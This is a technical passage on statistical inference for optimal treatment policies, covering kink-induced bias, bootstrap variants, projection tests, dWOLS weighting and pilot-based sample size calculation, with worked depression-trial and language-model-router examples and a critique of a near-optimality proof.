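For a whole population, the optimal value averages such maxima over people, and the kink matters when the choice makes no difference to the expected outcome for a positive share of them. Statisticians call this an *exceptional law*, although it is common in practice, since many treatments do nothing for some groups of patients. Luedtke and van der Laan (2016) prove in *Statistical inference for the mean outcome* that the kink is harmless in the special case where outcomes in this group do not vary. For example, if both language models always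 get a rating of 10 on some kind of request, the estimated difference there is exactly zero, with no noise to affect the maximum.

The ordinary bootstrap doesn't solve the problem. It draws $n$ records with replacement from the data, repeats the analysis many times, and estimates the sampling error from the spread of the results. In these repetitions, $\hat\psi$ takes the place of the true gain. Suppose $\psi$ is zero and $\hat\psi$ is one standard error above it. The resamples then behave like samples from a population whose true gain is one standard error, where the bias is 0.08 standard errors instead of 0.40. A larger sample doesn't help, because $\hat\psi$ is still typically about one standard error from zero.

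Luedtke and van der Laan simulated studies of 1,000 people in which a treatment raised the success rate from 40% to 60% in one of four equally common groups and had no effect in the other three. The ordinary bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true optimal value 77% of the time. In a second simulation, where the treatment had no effect on 42% of people, the intervals contained the true value only 65% of the time.

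### How a later decision distorts an earlier one

When a policy makes several decisions, analysts usually work backward from the last one. At each stage they estimate a *blip function*, the expected gain from an action over a reference action, given the history and assuming optimal choices afterwards. Judging a first prescription fairly means crediting each patient with the outcome that would have followed if the second decision had been optimal. With two decisions, Rose and colleagues use the *pseudo-outcome*

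$$\tilde Y_1 = Y + \max(0,\hat g_2) - A_2\,\hat g_2 ,$$

where $\hat g_2$ is the patient's estimated gain from action 1 over action 0 at the second decision. The last term removes the gain that the patient actually received, and the middle term adds the best one available.

The first-stage regression is fitted to pseudo-outcomes that contain the kink. Suppose that the two follow-up options are equally good after drug A, but one is clearly better after drug B. The pseudo-outcomes after drug A are then too high by 0.40 standard errors of $\hat g_2$ on average, while those after drug B are about right, so the regression overestimates the value of drug A relative to drug B. With $K$ decisions, only the estimates for the last decision are regular, and the kink affects the other $K-1$ sets of estimates.

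Rose, Laber and colleagues avoided this problem in the regular formulas of the previous section by assuming that second-stage gains are normally distributed across patients with the same first-stage history. Almost no patient then has a gain of exactly zero. Averaging a kinked function over a normal distribution gives a smooth function, so the usual theory applies.

### No estimator removes the bias everywhere

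A better estimator cannot fully solve this problem. Hirano and Porter proved in *Impossibility Results for Nondifferentiable Functionals* (2009 working paper; published in *Econometrica* in 2012) that if the target has a kink, no estimator is regular, and every estimator is biased, even in large samples, at some true parameter values near the kink.

In the example with one number, let $T(\hat\psi)$ be any estimate computed from $\hat\psi$. Its mean is an average of the values of $T$, weighted by a normal curve centered at the true $\psi$. Moving the curve changes this average smoothly, so the mean of $T$ has no corner as a function of $\psi$. But $\max(0,\psi)$ has a corner at zero, so the mean of $T$ cannot equal it for every $\psi$. Hirano and Porter extend this argument to large samples using the fact that, in well-behaved models, estimation from $n$ records becomes similar to estimation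 from a single normal observation as $n$ grows. Their theorem also covers procedures with several steps, such as a first estimate followed by a bias correction or a bootstrap adjustment.

Corrections therefore shift the bias from some values of the true gain to others. Subtracting 0.40 standard errors from the plug-in estimate removes the bias when the true gain is zero, but creates a bias of $-0.40$ standard errors when the true gain is large. Reporting a gain of zero unless $\hat\psi$ exceeds two standard errors cuts the bias at zero to 0.05 standard errors, but if the true gain is two standard errors, the estimate is too low by 0.60 standard errors on average. Hirano and Porter also cite a theorem by Doss and Sethuraman that the variance grows without limit when a sequence of corrections drives the bias toward zero at every value of the true gain.

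Valid confidence intervals are still possible. The theorem shows only that no single sample size makes the standard interval, an estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, reliable for every true distribution of the data.

### Taking the worst case over a confidence region

Rose and colleagues base their test on a *projection interval*. Let $\psi$ now stand for all the coefficients of the blip functions, and $\psi^*$ for their true values. For any candidate $\psi$, define an adjusted outcome as the recorded outcome plus, for each decision, the gain from the best action minus the gain from the logged action, both computed from $\psi$. Let $\hat V_n(\psi)$ be the average of the adjusted outcomes and $\hat\varsigma_n(\psi)$ their standard deviation. With $\psi$ held fixed, $\hat V_n(\psi)$ is an average of $n$ independent numbers, so it is approximately normal in large samples.

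The test first builds a region $\Psi_n$ that contains $\psi^*$ with probability at least $1-\vartheta_1$. It then computes a lower confidence limit for the value at every $\psi$ in the region and rejects $V(d^{\text{opt}})\le B_0$ only if the smallest of these limits reaches the baseline. In other words, every $\psi$ in $\Psi_n$ has to satisfy

$$\hat V_n(\psi)\ \ge\ B_0+\frac{\hat\varsigma_n(\psi)}{\sqrt n}\,z_{1-\vartheta_2} .$$

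Suppose that the hypothesis is true, so that $V(d^{\text{opt}})\le B_0$. If the region contains $\psi^*$, the smallest limit is no larger than the limit at $\psi^*$. Hence, in large samples,

$$P(\text{reject}) \le P(\psi^*\notin\Psi_n) + P(\psi^*\in\Psi_n \text{ and reject})$$
$$\le \vartheta_1 + P\left\{\hat V_n(\psi^*) - z_{1-\vartheta_2}\,\hat\varsigma_n(\psi^*)/\sqrt n \ge V(d^{\text{opt}})\right\}$$
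$$\le \vartheta_1+\vartheta_2 .$$

Choosing $\vartheta_1+\vartheta_2=\alpha$ gives a test of level $\alpha$. The proof does not use the distribution of the plug-in estimate, so the result holds no matter how many people are at the kink.

The test is conservative even when the kink is far away. Suppose there is one decision, the log chose between two actions with equal probability, outcomes have standard deviation $\sigma$ under either action, and the gain is clearly positive. With $\vartheta_1=\vartheta_2=0.025$, the region for the gain extends 2.24 standard errors to each side, and the test's lower limit is $4.20\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ below the estimated value. For a frozen policy, the lower limit of the ordinary 5% test is $2.33\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ below. Reaching 90% power therefore takes 2.1 times as many records as it would for a frozen policy. This factor grows with the number of coefficients.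 The second-stage model in the depression study has six, and a joint 97.5% region for six coefficients extends 3.80 standard errors in every direction, which raises the factor to 3.3, other things equal.

When the policy makes several decisions, the region is hard to build because the earlier estimates are non-regular. One solution is to nest the regions. For each candidate value of the later coefficients, the analyst recomputes the pseudo-outcomes, which then contain no estimated maximum, and forms an ordinary region for the earlier coefficients. The full region contains all these combinations. It becomes more conservative with every added stage, and searching it for the smallest limit takes a lot of computation, so Rose and colleagues use a modified bootstrap for the earlier stages.

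### Resampling fewer records

The *m-out-of-n bootstrap* draws $m<n$ records at a time. Suppose again that the true gain is zero and $\hat\psi$ lies one standard error above it. If $m=n/100$, the standard error of the resampled estimates is ten times that of $\hat\psi$, so $\hat\psi$ is only 0.1 resampling standard errors from zero. The bias in the resamples is then 0.35 resampling standard errors, close to the correct 0.40. But the method also makes small real gains look like zero. For example, a true gain of two standard errors is only 0.2 resampling standard errors.

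In theory, $m$ must grow without limit while $m/n$ tends to zero. If nobody is indifferent, however, the ordinary bootstrap works and a smaller $m$ only wastes precision. Chakraborty, Laber and Zhao (2013), in *Inference for Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, therefore adapt $m$ to the data. Let $p$ be the share of people for whom the two actions at the next decision are equally good. The resample size is

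$$m = n^{\frac{1+\kappa(1-p)}{1+\kappa}},$$

where $\kappa>0$ sets how far $m$ may fall. The analyst estimates $p$ by the share of people whose confidence interval for the gain includes zero. In a small pilot the intervals are wide, so this share tends to include many people with real but modest gains, which makes $m$ smaller and the result more cautious.

The depression study used $\kappa=0.2$ and a pilot of 400 patients. With those settings the formula gives:

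| Share indifferent, $p$ | Resample size $m$ | Approximate widening of the interval, $\sqrt{n/m}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 312 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 243 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 147 | 1.65 |

The intervals are wider because their length is proportional to $1/\sqrt m$ rather than $1/\sqrt n$. The widening factor also grows with the sample size, and at $p=0.5$ it rises from 1.28 with 400 records to 1.43 with 5,000.

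Chakraborty and colleagues' method dealt with two decisions, where only the first-stage estimates are non-regular. Rose and colleagues extended it to any number of decisions. The analyst uses ordinary intervals at the last decision to estimate $p$ for the decision before it, then uses that estimate to compute m-out-of-n intervals for the gains at that earlier decision, counts how many include zero, and moves back another stage. The largest estimate of $p$ determines a single $m$ for all stages except the last, which keeps its ordinary region. A second layer of bootstrapping can choose $\kappa$ from the data, but the public implementation that Simoneau describes in *chooseM* is valid for two decisions only.

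The depression pilot shows how imprecise the results of such a procedure may be. For the second decision, the 95% interval for the model's constant term, the part of the gain that doesn't depend on patient characteristics, ran from $-2.27$ to 2.39 points. For the first decision, it ran from $-15.53$ to 11.32 on a symptom scale of 0 to 24. Not all of that width comes from the kink, but any test that takes the worst case over a region this wide will need a large study.

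Analysts who estimate propensities with machine learning often use *cross-fitting*, in which each part of the data gets predictions from a model trained on the other parts. *Using Machine Learning to Improve Control for Confounding* points out that a bootstrap sample can put copies of the same record into different parts, so the parts are no longer independent. This is another reason the paper uses the m-out-of-n bootstrap.

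### Methods that could need fewer records

Laber, Lizotte and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic treatment regimes*, proposed an adaptive interval for the coefficients of an optimal policy that uses the worst case only near the kink. Other methods don't use the worst case and are designed to give a normal interval whose length shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

Luedtke and van der Laan never evaluate a policy on records that helped to choose it. They learn a policy from a first chunk of data and evaluate it on the next chunk with a doubly robust estimator. Then they relearn the policy from both chunks, evaluate it on a third, and so on through the data. The final estimate is a weighted average that gives less weight to noisier evaluations. Because each policy is fixed before its test records are used, the estimate is approximately normal even if the learned policies keep switching actions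 for people who do equally well under either. Splitting the data once into halves also works, but gives confidence intervals about 1.4 times as long. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results does not give valid standard intervals when there are such people, because the two estimates depend on each other in a complicated way.

For a two-sided interval, the learned policy's loss has to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$. Luedtke and van der Laan derive this from a *margin condition*. If $g(X)$ is a person's gain from the alternative action, then for some constants $C$ and $a>0$,

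$$P\{0<|g(X)|\le t\}\le C\,t^{a}\quad\text{for all } t>0 .$$

The condition limits how many people have small nonzero gains, but allows any number to have a gain of exactly zero. It holds with $a=1$ when the nonzero gains have a bounded density near zero. The error in the estimated gains then has to fall faster than $n^{-3/8}$, whereas many causal estimates need only $n^{-1/4}$. With sixteen times as much data, the error must shrink by more than a factor of 2.8 instead of 2.

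A one-sided test of $V(d^{\text{opt}})\le B_0$ doesn't need the margin condition. None of the successive policies evaluated can have a higher value than the optimal one, so a lower limit for their average value is also a lower limit for the optimal value. If the logging probabilities are known, the test remains valid even when the outcome model is wrong. Luedtke and van der Laan also show that if the values of the successive policies converge quickly enough, their interval covers the value of the policy learned from all the records, which is the value that matters to someone planning a release.

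In their simulations with indifferent people, m-out-of-n intervals with adequate coverage were 1.5 to 2 times as long as theirs. Shortening those intervals to match would take at least 2.25 to 4 times as many records. Their method loses some power, however, because the early policies are worse than the final one and pull the estimate down. The result also depends on the order of the records, so an evaluator should fix the order in advance to avoid reshuffling until the test passes.

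Whitehouse, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing*, round off the kink instead. For the choice between a gain of 0 and a gain of $\psi$, they replace the maximum by

$$\frac{\psi}{1+e^{-\beta\psi}},$$

which approaches $\max(0,\psi)$ as $\beta$ grows. The choice of curve matters. A common alternative, the softplus function, exceeds the maximum by $0.69/\beta$ when the actions are tied, which is generally too much for a normal interval. The softmax curve is exactly right at a tie. It falls short only near ties, by at most $0.28/\beta$, and a density condition much like the margin condition keeps the number of people there small. In one simulation with 5,000 records $\beta$ was about 27, so smoothing took at most 0.01 from anyone's gain.

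The method needs only a fixed number of model fits and, when nobody is indifferent, gives an interval as short as if the optimal policy were known in advance. The general version requires the same fast regression rates as Luedtke and van der Laan's method. A second version relaxes this requirement by assuming, as Rose and colleagues do, that the blip function is linear in known features. With a fifth of the population indifferent, 92% to 93% of the general version's 95% intervals contained the true value when $\beta$ matched the density condition. The linear version reached 94%, but in an easier simulation with no indifferent people. There is also no established way to choose $\beta$ from the data, and smoothing too much lowered coverage. Hirano and Porter's theorem still applies. If many people have gains of about $1/\sqrt n$, smoothing makes the estimate too low by an amount comparable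 to its standard error.

The linear version would be the easiest substitute for the projection interval in a sample size calculation, because it keeps the same model of treatment effects. It could bring the power requirement close to that of a frozen policy. In the depression study as planned, this would reduce the sample size by at most 18%, because the near-optimality condition would then determine it. The reduction could be much larger with the higher threshold needed for certification, where the power condition requires far more patients than the near-optimality condition. But planners would largely have to assume that the density condition holds, because a pilot of 400 patients gives little information about how many people have gains close to zero.

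## How the pilot-based procedure computes a sample size

Rose and colleagues estimate the power of the worst-case test by simulation, because the lowest confidence limit over a region of blip coefficients has a complicated distribution and no simple formula gives the power. They treat the pilot as the whole population, draw many simulated studies of the planned size from it, and count how many pass the test. The sample size for the power condition is the smallest size at which enough of them pass. A separate calculation on the simulated studies gives a size for near-optimality.

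### What the analyst supplies

The program needs a pilot of $n_0$ trajectories from the population that the full study will cover. It also needs the baseline $B_0$, the constants $\eta$, $\alpha$ and $\phi$ for the power condition, and the constants $\varepsilon$ and $\zeta$ for the near-optimality condition.

The analyst then chooses three models for each decision. The *blip model* describes the gain from action 1 over action 0. The *treatment-free model* describes the expected outcome if everyone got action 0 at this decision and the best actions afterwards. The *propensity model* describes how often the log chose action 1. Rose and colleagues use logistic regression for the propensities and linear models for the other two:

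$$\gamma_k(h_k,a_k;\psi_k)=a_k\,h_{k,\psi}^{\top}\psi_k,\qquad g_k(h_k;\beta_k)=h_{k,\beta}^{\top}\beta_k .$$

Here $h_{k,\psi}$ contains a 1 and the features that may change which action is better, while $h_{k,\beta}$ contains a 1 and the features that predict the outcome. For the company that routes requests between a small and a large language model, let action 1 be the large model and $x$ equal 1 for hard requests and 0 for simple ones. With $h_\psi=(1,x)$, the gain from the large model is $\psi_0$ on simple requests and $\psi_0+\psi_1$ on hard ones. The learned policy chooses the large model wherever the estimated gain is positive, so it depends only on the blip model. The other two models only help to estimate the blip coefficients.

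A company that stored its randomization probabilities can use them directly. For other logs, propensities can be estimated with logistic regression or with alternatives such as the SuperLearner algorithm. In the simulations of *Using Machine Learning to Improve Control for Confounding*, SuperLearner performed at least as well as logistic regression when the data followed a simple model, and often better when they did not.

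### Working backward through the decisions

The fitting method is *dynamic weighted ordinary least squares*, or dWOLS, which Wallace and Moodie introduced in 2015. Ahmadi Nadi and Wallace (2025), in *Recent advances in doubly-robust weighted ordinary least squares techniques*, describe it as a compromise between two older methods, Q-learning, which is simple but sensitive to wrong models, and G-estimation, which is more robust but harder to carry out. An R package, DTRreg, performs the fits. For $K$ decisions, the steps are:

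1. At the last decision, estimate the propensity $\hat\pi_K$ and give each trajectory the weight $|A_K-\hat\pi_K|$.
2. Regress the outcome $Y$ on $h_{K,\beta}$ and $A_K h_{K,\psi}$ by weighted least squares. The coefficients on $A_K h_{K,\psi}$ are $\hat\psi_K$.
3. Compute each trajectory's *regret*, the gain from the best action minus the gain from the logged one:
$$\mu_K = h_{K,\psi}^{\top}\hat\psi_K\,\{\mathbf 1(h_{K,\psi}^{\top}\hat\psi_K>0)-A_K\}.$$
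4. Add the regret to $Y$. The sum is the pseudo-outcome for decision $K-1$.
5. Repeat the steps at decision $K-1$ with the pseudo-outcome in place of $Y$, and continue back to the first decision, adding one more regret each time.

Suppose a patient ends with an outcome of 6, and the model estimates that switching drugs at the second visit adds 2 points. If the doctor did not switch, the regret is 2 and the pseudo-outcome is 8. If the doctor did switch, the regret is zero and the pseudo-outcome stays at 6.

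### What the weights do

We can work one stage by hand using eight invented records from the router, with no noise in the ratings. In these records, the router sent half of the simple requests and a quarter of the hard ones to the large model.

| Request | Model in the log | Number of records | Rating | Weight $\lvert a-\pi\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple | small | 2 | 7 | 0.50 |
| simple | large | 2 | 8 | 0.50 |
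| hard | small | 3 | 4 | 0.25 |
| hard | large | 1 | 5 | 0.75 |

The large model rates one point higher on both kinds. Now suppose the analyst overlooks difficulty and fits only a constant rating plus a constant gain. Without weights, the average rating is 7.0 for the large model and 5.2 for the small one, so the estimated gain is 1.8. It is too high because the large model got a larger share of the simple requests. With weights, the averages are

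$$\frac{2(0.5)(8)+0.75(5)}{1.75}=6.71\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{2(0.5)(7)+3(0.25)(4)}{1.75}=5.71,$$

and the estimated gain is exactly 1.

The weights work because they satisfy a balance condition, which *Variable Selection in Regression-based Estimation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2021) gives as

$$\pi(h)\,w(1,h)=\{1-\pi(h)\}\,w(0,h).$$

If the propensity model is correct, weighting makes both actions equally common at every history. Anything missing from the treatment-free model then affects both actions equally and cancels out of the comparison. If the treatment-free model is correct instead, wrong propensities do no harm in a large sample. dWOLS is therefore doubly robust, meaning that it needs a correct blip model and either a correct propensity model or a correct treatment-free model.

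Inverse propensity weights satisfy the same condition, but they give a weight of 100 to an action that the logging policy chose 1% of the time, whereas the weight $|a-\pi|$ never exceeds 1. *Double robust estimation of partially adaptive treatment strategies* (2021) identifies the $|a-\pi|$ weights as *overlap weights*, which under some assumptions give the most precise weighted estimate of a certain average treatment effect. They are precise because they give little total weight to histories at which the logging policy nearly always took the same action. This does no harm if the blip model is correct everywhere, but otherwise the fitted blip mostly describes histories at which the logging policy chose each action often.

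Double robustness also requires the treatment-free model to include every feature in the blip model, even if the propensities are exactly right. This requirement is easy to overlook when writing the program. Suppose the analyst of the eight records includes difficulty in the blip model, so that the gain can depend on it, but leaves it out of the treatment-free model. The regression then fits a single small-model rating of 5.71 to all requests. The estimated gain from the large model becomes $8-5.71=2.29$ on simple requests and $5-5.71=-0.71$ on hard ones. The learned policy would send hard requests to the small model and lose a rating point on each. Adding difficulty to the treatment-free model restores the correct gain of 1 for both kinds.

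### From blip coefficients to a test

In terms of regrets, the adjusted outcome behind the projection interval and its average are

$$Y(\psi)=Y+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu_k(H_k,A_k;\psi_k),\qquad \hat V_n(\psi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n Y_i(\psi).$$

Ahmadi Nadi and Wallace explain that the expected outcome of a series of actions is the expected outcome under optimal treatment minus the regrets of those actions. Adding the regrets back therefore gives the optimal value, so at the true coefficients $\psi^*$ the mean of $Y(\psi^*)$ is $V(d^{\text{opt}})$. In the eight records, the estimated gain of 1 raises each of the five small-model ratings by one point. The average rises from 5.875 to 6.5, the average the large model would have scored on all eight requests.

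The projection test from the previous section passes if, for every $\psi$ in the region $\Psi_n$,

$$\frac{\sqrt n\,\{\hat V_n(\psi)-B_0\}}{\hat\varsigma_n(\psi)}\ \ge\ z_{1-\vartheta_2},$$

where $\vartheta_1+\vartheta_2=\alpha$ as before. The regression's usual robust standard errors give the region for the last decision, and the m-out-of-n bootstrap supplies the rest. The analyst has to divide $\vartheta_1$ among the decisions, and then among the coefficients wherever each coefficient has its own interval. Otherwise the region as a whole misses $\psi^*$ too often.

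The split of $\alpha$ has little effect on the sample size. Rose and colleagues (2019) used $\vartheta_1=0.01$ and $\vartheta_2=0.04$ in their procedure for randomized trials. For a single decision with one clearly positive gain and an evenly randomized log, this split requires about 4% more records than an even split.

With linear blips, $\hat V_n(\psi)$ is convex in $\psi$, so a standard optimizer can find its minimum. But the limit subtracts a multiple of $\hat\varsigma_n(\psi)$, which can create several local minima, so the program should search for the lowest limit over the region from several starting points.

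### Drawing large studies from a small pilot

To see what determines the power, write $V(\psi)$ for the population mean of $Y(\psi)$ and split the test statistic into sampling error and signal:

$$\frac{\sqrt n\,\{\hat V_n(\psi)-V(\psi)\}}{\hat\varsigma_n(\psi)}+\frac{\sqrt n\,\{V(\psi)-B_0\}}{\hat\varsigma_n(\psi)} .$$

The *oversampling bootstrap* imitates both terms. The pilot's average $\hat V_{n_0}(\psi)$ takes the place of the unknown $V(\psi)$, and the average in a resample, $\hat V^{(b)}(\psi)$, takes the place of $\hat V_n(\psi)$. For each candidate size $n$, the program does the following:

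1. Draw $n$ whole trajectories from the pilot, with replacement.
2. Refit all the models to this resample and build its confidence region $\Psi^{(b)}$.
3. Compute
$$T^{(b)}=\inf_{\psi\in\Psi^{(b)}}\frac{\sqrt n\,\{\hat V^{(b)}(\psi)-\hat V_{n_0}(\psi)\}+\sqrt n\,\min\{\hat V_{n_0}(\psi)-B_0,\ \eta\}}{\hat\varsigma^{(b)}(\psi)} .$$
4. Count a pass if $T^{(b)}\ge z_{1-\vartheta_2}$.
5. Repeat many times and record the share of passes, which estimates the power at size $n$.

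The sample size for the power condition is the smallest $n$ whose share reaches $1-\phi$. The preprint uses the 2019 paper's notation for this target, $1-\gamma$. When Rose and colleagues drew studies of 5,230 patients from a pilot of 400, each pilot patient appeared about 13 times per resample on average.

The estimated shares are noisy. Rose and colleagues use 500 resamples per candidate size in their simulations, which gives a share near 90% a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. They reduce this noise by fitting a straight line to the estimated power at sizes near the target and reading the required sample size off the line. They leave out sizes far from the target because power is roughly linear in $n$ only over a short range.

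The computation is heavy with several decisions because step 2 then needs its own bootstrap, which is unnecessary with one decision. Ten candidate sizes, with 500 resamples each and 500 inner resamples for every region, require 2.5 million refits of the models.

A simple case with a known answer helps check a program. Suppose the router chose evenly between the models during logging, ratings have standard deviation 3, the gain is constant and clearly positive, and the margin is 0.3. If $\alpha=0.05$ is split evenly and the target is 90% power, normal approximations give about 3,600 requests. On a large simulated pilot of this kind, with the large model at least 0.3 above the baseline, the program should stop near that number.

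### Why the effect is capped at the margin

The minimum in step 3 keeps the study from being too small when the pilot overestimates the policy's advantage over the baseline. Suppose the standard deviation is 3 and the pilot estimates an advantage of 0.6. The textbook formula for a frozen policy then gives a sample size of 214 records. If the true advantage is only 0.3, a study of that size has a 43% chance of detecting it. Capping the estimate at $\eta=0.3$ raises the sample size to 857 records and the power to 90%. If the true advantage is 0.6, the larger study will almost certainly detect it. Rose and colleagues (2019) wanted this behavior, with the target power at the smallest effect of interest and more power for larger effects.

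In terms of the program, the cap lowers $\hat V^{(b)}(\psi)$ by whatever amount the pilot's estimate exceeds $B_0+\eta$ and then applies the ordinary test.

The cap does not help when the pilot underestimates the advantage. If the pilot estimates an advantage of 0.15, the same formula gives 3,426 records, although 857 would be enough to detect an advantage of 0.3. If the pilot's estimate of the optimal value is no higher than the baseline, no sample size will reach the target, and Rose and colleagues record the required size as infinite.

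### The calculation for near-optimality

For the near-optimality condition, Rose and colleagues look at how much the estimation error varies across the region. Write $e_n(\psi)=\hat V_n(\psi)-V(\psi)$ for the error, and define the *spread*

$$S_n=\sup_{\psi\in\Psi_n}e_n(\psi)-\inf_{\psi\in\Psi_n}e_n(\psi).$$

Suppose that the region contains both the true coefficients $\psi^*$ and the learned ones $\hat\psi$, and that $\hat V_n(\hat\psi)\ge\hat V_n(\psi^*)$, apart from a negligible error. Then

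$$V(\hat\psi)=\hat V_n(\hat\psi)-e_n(\hat\psi)\ \ge\ \hat V_n(\psi^*)-e_n(\hat\psi)$$
$$=V(\psi^*)+e_n(\psi^*)-e_n(\hat\psi)\ \ge\ V(d^{\text{opt}})-S_n .$$

If the region excludes $\psi^*$ with probability at most $\vartheta_1$ and the spread exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\vartheta_2$, then $V(\hat\psi)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value with probability at least $1-\vartheta_1-\vartheta_2$. The analyst chooses $\vartheta_1+\vartheta_2\le\zeta$ so that this probability is at least $1-\zeta$.

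The program computes the spread in every resample, using $\hat V^{(b)}(\psi)-\hat V_{n_0}(\psi)$ as the error, and takes the $1-\vartheta_2$ quantile over the resamples. The sample size for near-optimality is the smallest $n$ at which this quantile is at most $\varepsilon$. The study uses the larger of this size and the one for the power condition.

### A gap in the near-optimality argument

The argument bounds $V(\hat\psi)$, the mean of $Y(\hat\psi)$, but the near-optimality condition concerns $V(\hat d_n)$, which can be very different. $V(\hat d_n)$ is the mean outcome if everyone were treated according to the learned policy.

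Doubling the coefficients makes this easy to see. A policy depends only on the sign of the estimated gains, so $2\psi^*$ gives the same optimal policy as $\psi^*$. But with linear blips, doubling the coefficients doubles every regret, and therefore

$$V(2\psi^*)=\mathbb E(Y)+2\{V(d^{\text{opt}})-\mathbb E(Y)\}=2V(d^{\text{opt}})-\mathbb E(Y).$$

If the eight records were the whole population, this would be $2(6.5)-5.875=7.125$, a mean rating that no policy can reach. A bad policy can also have a high $V(\psi)$. If the estimated gain is $-3$, the policy sends everything to the small model and has a true value of 5.5, but $V(-3)=7.0$. A lower bound on $V(\hat\psi)$ therefore does not reliably indicate how well the learned policy performs.

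The assumption that $\hat V_n(\hat\psi)\ge\hat V_n(\psi^*)$ can also fail, because dWOLS chooses coefficients to fit the outcomes rather than to maximize $\hat V_n$. When the large model's gain is clearly positive, the regression underestimates it in about half of all samples, and in those samples $\hat V_n(\hat\psi)$ is lower than $\hat V_n(\psi^*)$. The difference is typically proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, which is too large to ignore in the argument.

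These problems can make the computed sample size far too small. Take the router with an evenly randomized log, ratings with standard deviation 3, and a constant gain $\psi$ from the large model. Let $\bar A$ be the share of logged requests that went to the large model and $\bar Y$ the average rating. The error is then

$$e_n(\psi)=\{\bar Y-\mathbb E(Y)\}-\psi\,(\bar A-\tfrac12).$$

The first term is the same for every $\psi$, so the spread equals $|\bar A-\frac12|$ times the width of the confidence interval for the gain. Both factors shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, so the spread shrinks like $1/n$. The spread mainly reflects how unevenly the requests in the log happened to split, which has little to do with whether the learned policy picks the better model.

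With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\zeta=0.1$ split evenly, the spread's quantile is about $23/n$, and the calculation gives 231 requests. At that size, the estimated gain has a standard error of 0.39. If the true gain is just over 0.1, the regression estimates the wrong sign 40% of the time, and the learned policy then loses more than $\varepsilon$. Reducing this probability to the promised 10% takes 5,913 requests. Taking the larger of the two computed sizes is not necessarily enough, because with the 3,600 requests from the power calculation above, the learned policy would still pick the worse model 16% of the time.

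In the 2019 procedure for randomized trials, Rose and colleagues kept the two values separate by estimating the policy's value with a weighted mean of outcomes, using the known randomization probabilities. The expected value of that mean is the true value of the policy that the coefficients define, even if the coefficients are wrong. The 2022 procedure instead uses the mean of $Y(\psi)$, whose expected value is the policy's true value at $\psi^*$ but not in general.

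This criticism concerns the argument in the 2022 preprint. The abstract of the journal version, *Using Pilot Data for Power Analysis of Observational Studies*, gives the same guarantee about the learned policy's value. In the preprint's simulations, every learned policy came within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. Those simulations used models with many more coefficients than the router example, which tends to widen the spread and so increase the sample size. They show that the calculation can give a large enough sample in practice, but they do not fix the flaw in the proof.

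The power condition is unaffected, because the proof of the test's level uses only $V(\psi^*)=V(d^{\text{opt}})$ and the bootstrap simulates the test as the analyst will run it. Certification is affected, however, because testing against $B_0+\varepsilon$ limits false certifications only if the learned policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum with probability $1-\zeta$. The preprint's calculation does not establish this.

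### A safer calculation

For a single decision, a valid bound follows directly from the confidence region. If the true coefficients were $\psi$, the learned policy would lose

$$L(\hat\psi,\psi)=\mathbb E\big[\,|h_\psi^{\top}\psi|\;\mathbf 1\{\text{the policies for }\hat\psi\text{ and }\psi\text{ choose different actions}\}\big].$$

If the region contains $\psi^*$, the actual loss is at most the largest $L(\hat\psi,\psi)$ over the region. The program can estimate this worst loss in each resample and look for the smallest $n$ at which it stays below $\varepsilon$ often enough. In the router example, a 90% interval for the gain extends 1.645 standard errors to each side. Keeping that distance, and therefore the worst loss, to at most 0.1 takes about 9,700 requests. This is more than the 5,913 strictly necessary, but the guarantee holds for any true gain.

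With several decisions, the total loss is the sum of the learned policy's regrets, averaged over the histories that policy would produce. The log contains histories produced by other actions, so the later regrets need inverse propensity weights, which make the estimate less precise. A company that stored its propensities could instead estimate policy values with a weighted mean, as in the 2019 procedure. Another option is to hold out part of the log for the final test.

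### Consistency and small pilots

Rose and colleagues state three technical conditions under which the bootstrap power calculation is consistent, in addition to the causal assumptions and a correct blip model:

- The variance of $Y(\psi)$ must be finite and stay above zero across all candidate $\psi$.
- The averages of $Y(\psi)$ and its square must approach their means at the usual rate for all $\psi$ at once. Statisticians express this by requiring the functions to form *Donsker classes*. Linear blip models satisfy it if the coefficients are bounded and the data do not have very heavy tails.
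- The mean of $Y(\psi)$ must change continuously near $\psi^*$.

The proof follows the one from 2019 and lets both $n_0$ and $n$ go to infinity. The 2019 paper focuses on the case where $n$ goes to infinity first, because a full study is usually much larger than its pilot.

The pilot and the resample size $n$ both have to grow because they control different errors. Larger resamples show how a larger study would behave if the pilot were the population, but they add no information about the real population. If $n$ grows while the pilot stays at 50 records, the resampled estimates converge to the pilot's estimate, including any error in it.

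A consistent method can also give a poor estimate of the sample size needed for 90% power. For any fixed advantage over the baseline, power approaches 100% as $n$ grows, so a method can be right in the limit without being accurate at 90%. Studies with 90% power are typically designed to detect an advantage of a few of their own standard errors. If the study is much larger than the pilot, that advantage can be smaller than the pilot's standard error.

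In the router example, with a clearly better large model and an evenly randomized log, a pilot of $n_0$ requests estimates the optimal value with a standard error of $4.24/\sqrt{n_0}$. For 50 requests this is 0.60, twice the margin of 0.3. Even if the optimal policy beats the baseline by 0.3, 31% of pilots this size will give an estimate that does not beat the baseline, and the program will return an infinite sample size. With 400 requests, this happens in 8% of pilots. Reducing it to below 1% requires a pilot of about 1,080 requests, nearly a third of the 3,600 that the full study needs.

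## How accurate a sample size computed from a pilot is

Two pilots from the same population give two different sample sizes. Rose and colleagues used simulated patients, whose true optimal value they knew, to measure how much the computed sizes vary and whether studies of those sizes meet their targets. In each of 500 repetitions, they drew a pilot, computed a sample size from it, drew a new study of that size and checked whether it met the target.

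### A simulation with three decisions

Each simulated patient went through three decisions with two options each. The logging policy chose with probabilities that depended on the patient's covariates. The blip and propensity models had the right form, but the treatment-free models left out a squared term, so the estimates relied on double robustness. The margin $\eta$ was 1.4 points, a standardized effect of 0.72. For that margin, the textbook formula gives a sample size of only 17 patients for a test of a fixed policy that all of them follow, at a 5% level and 90% power.

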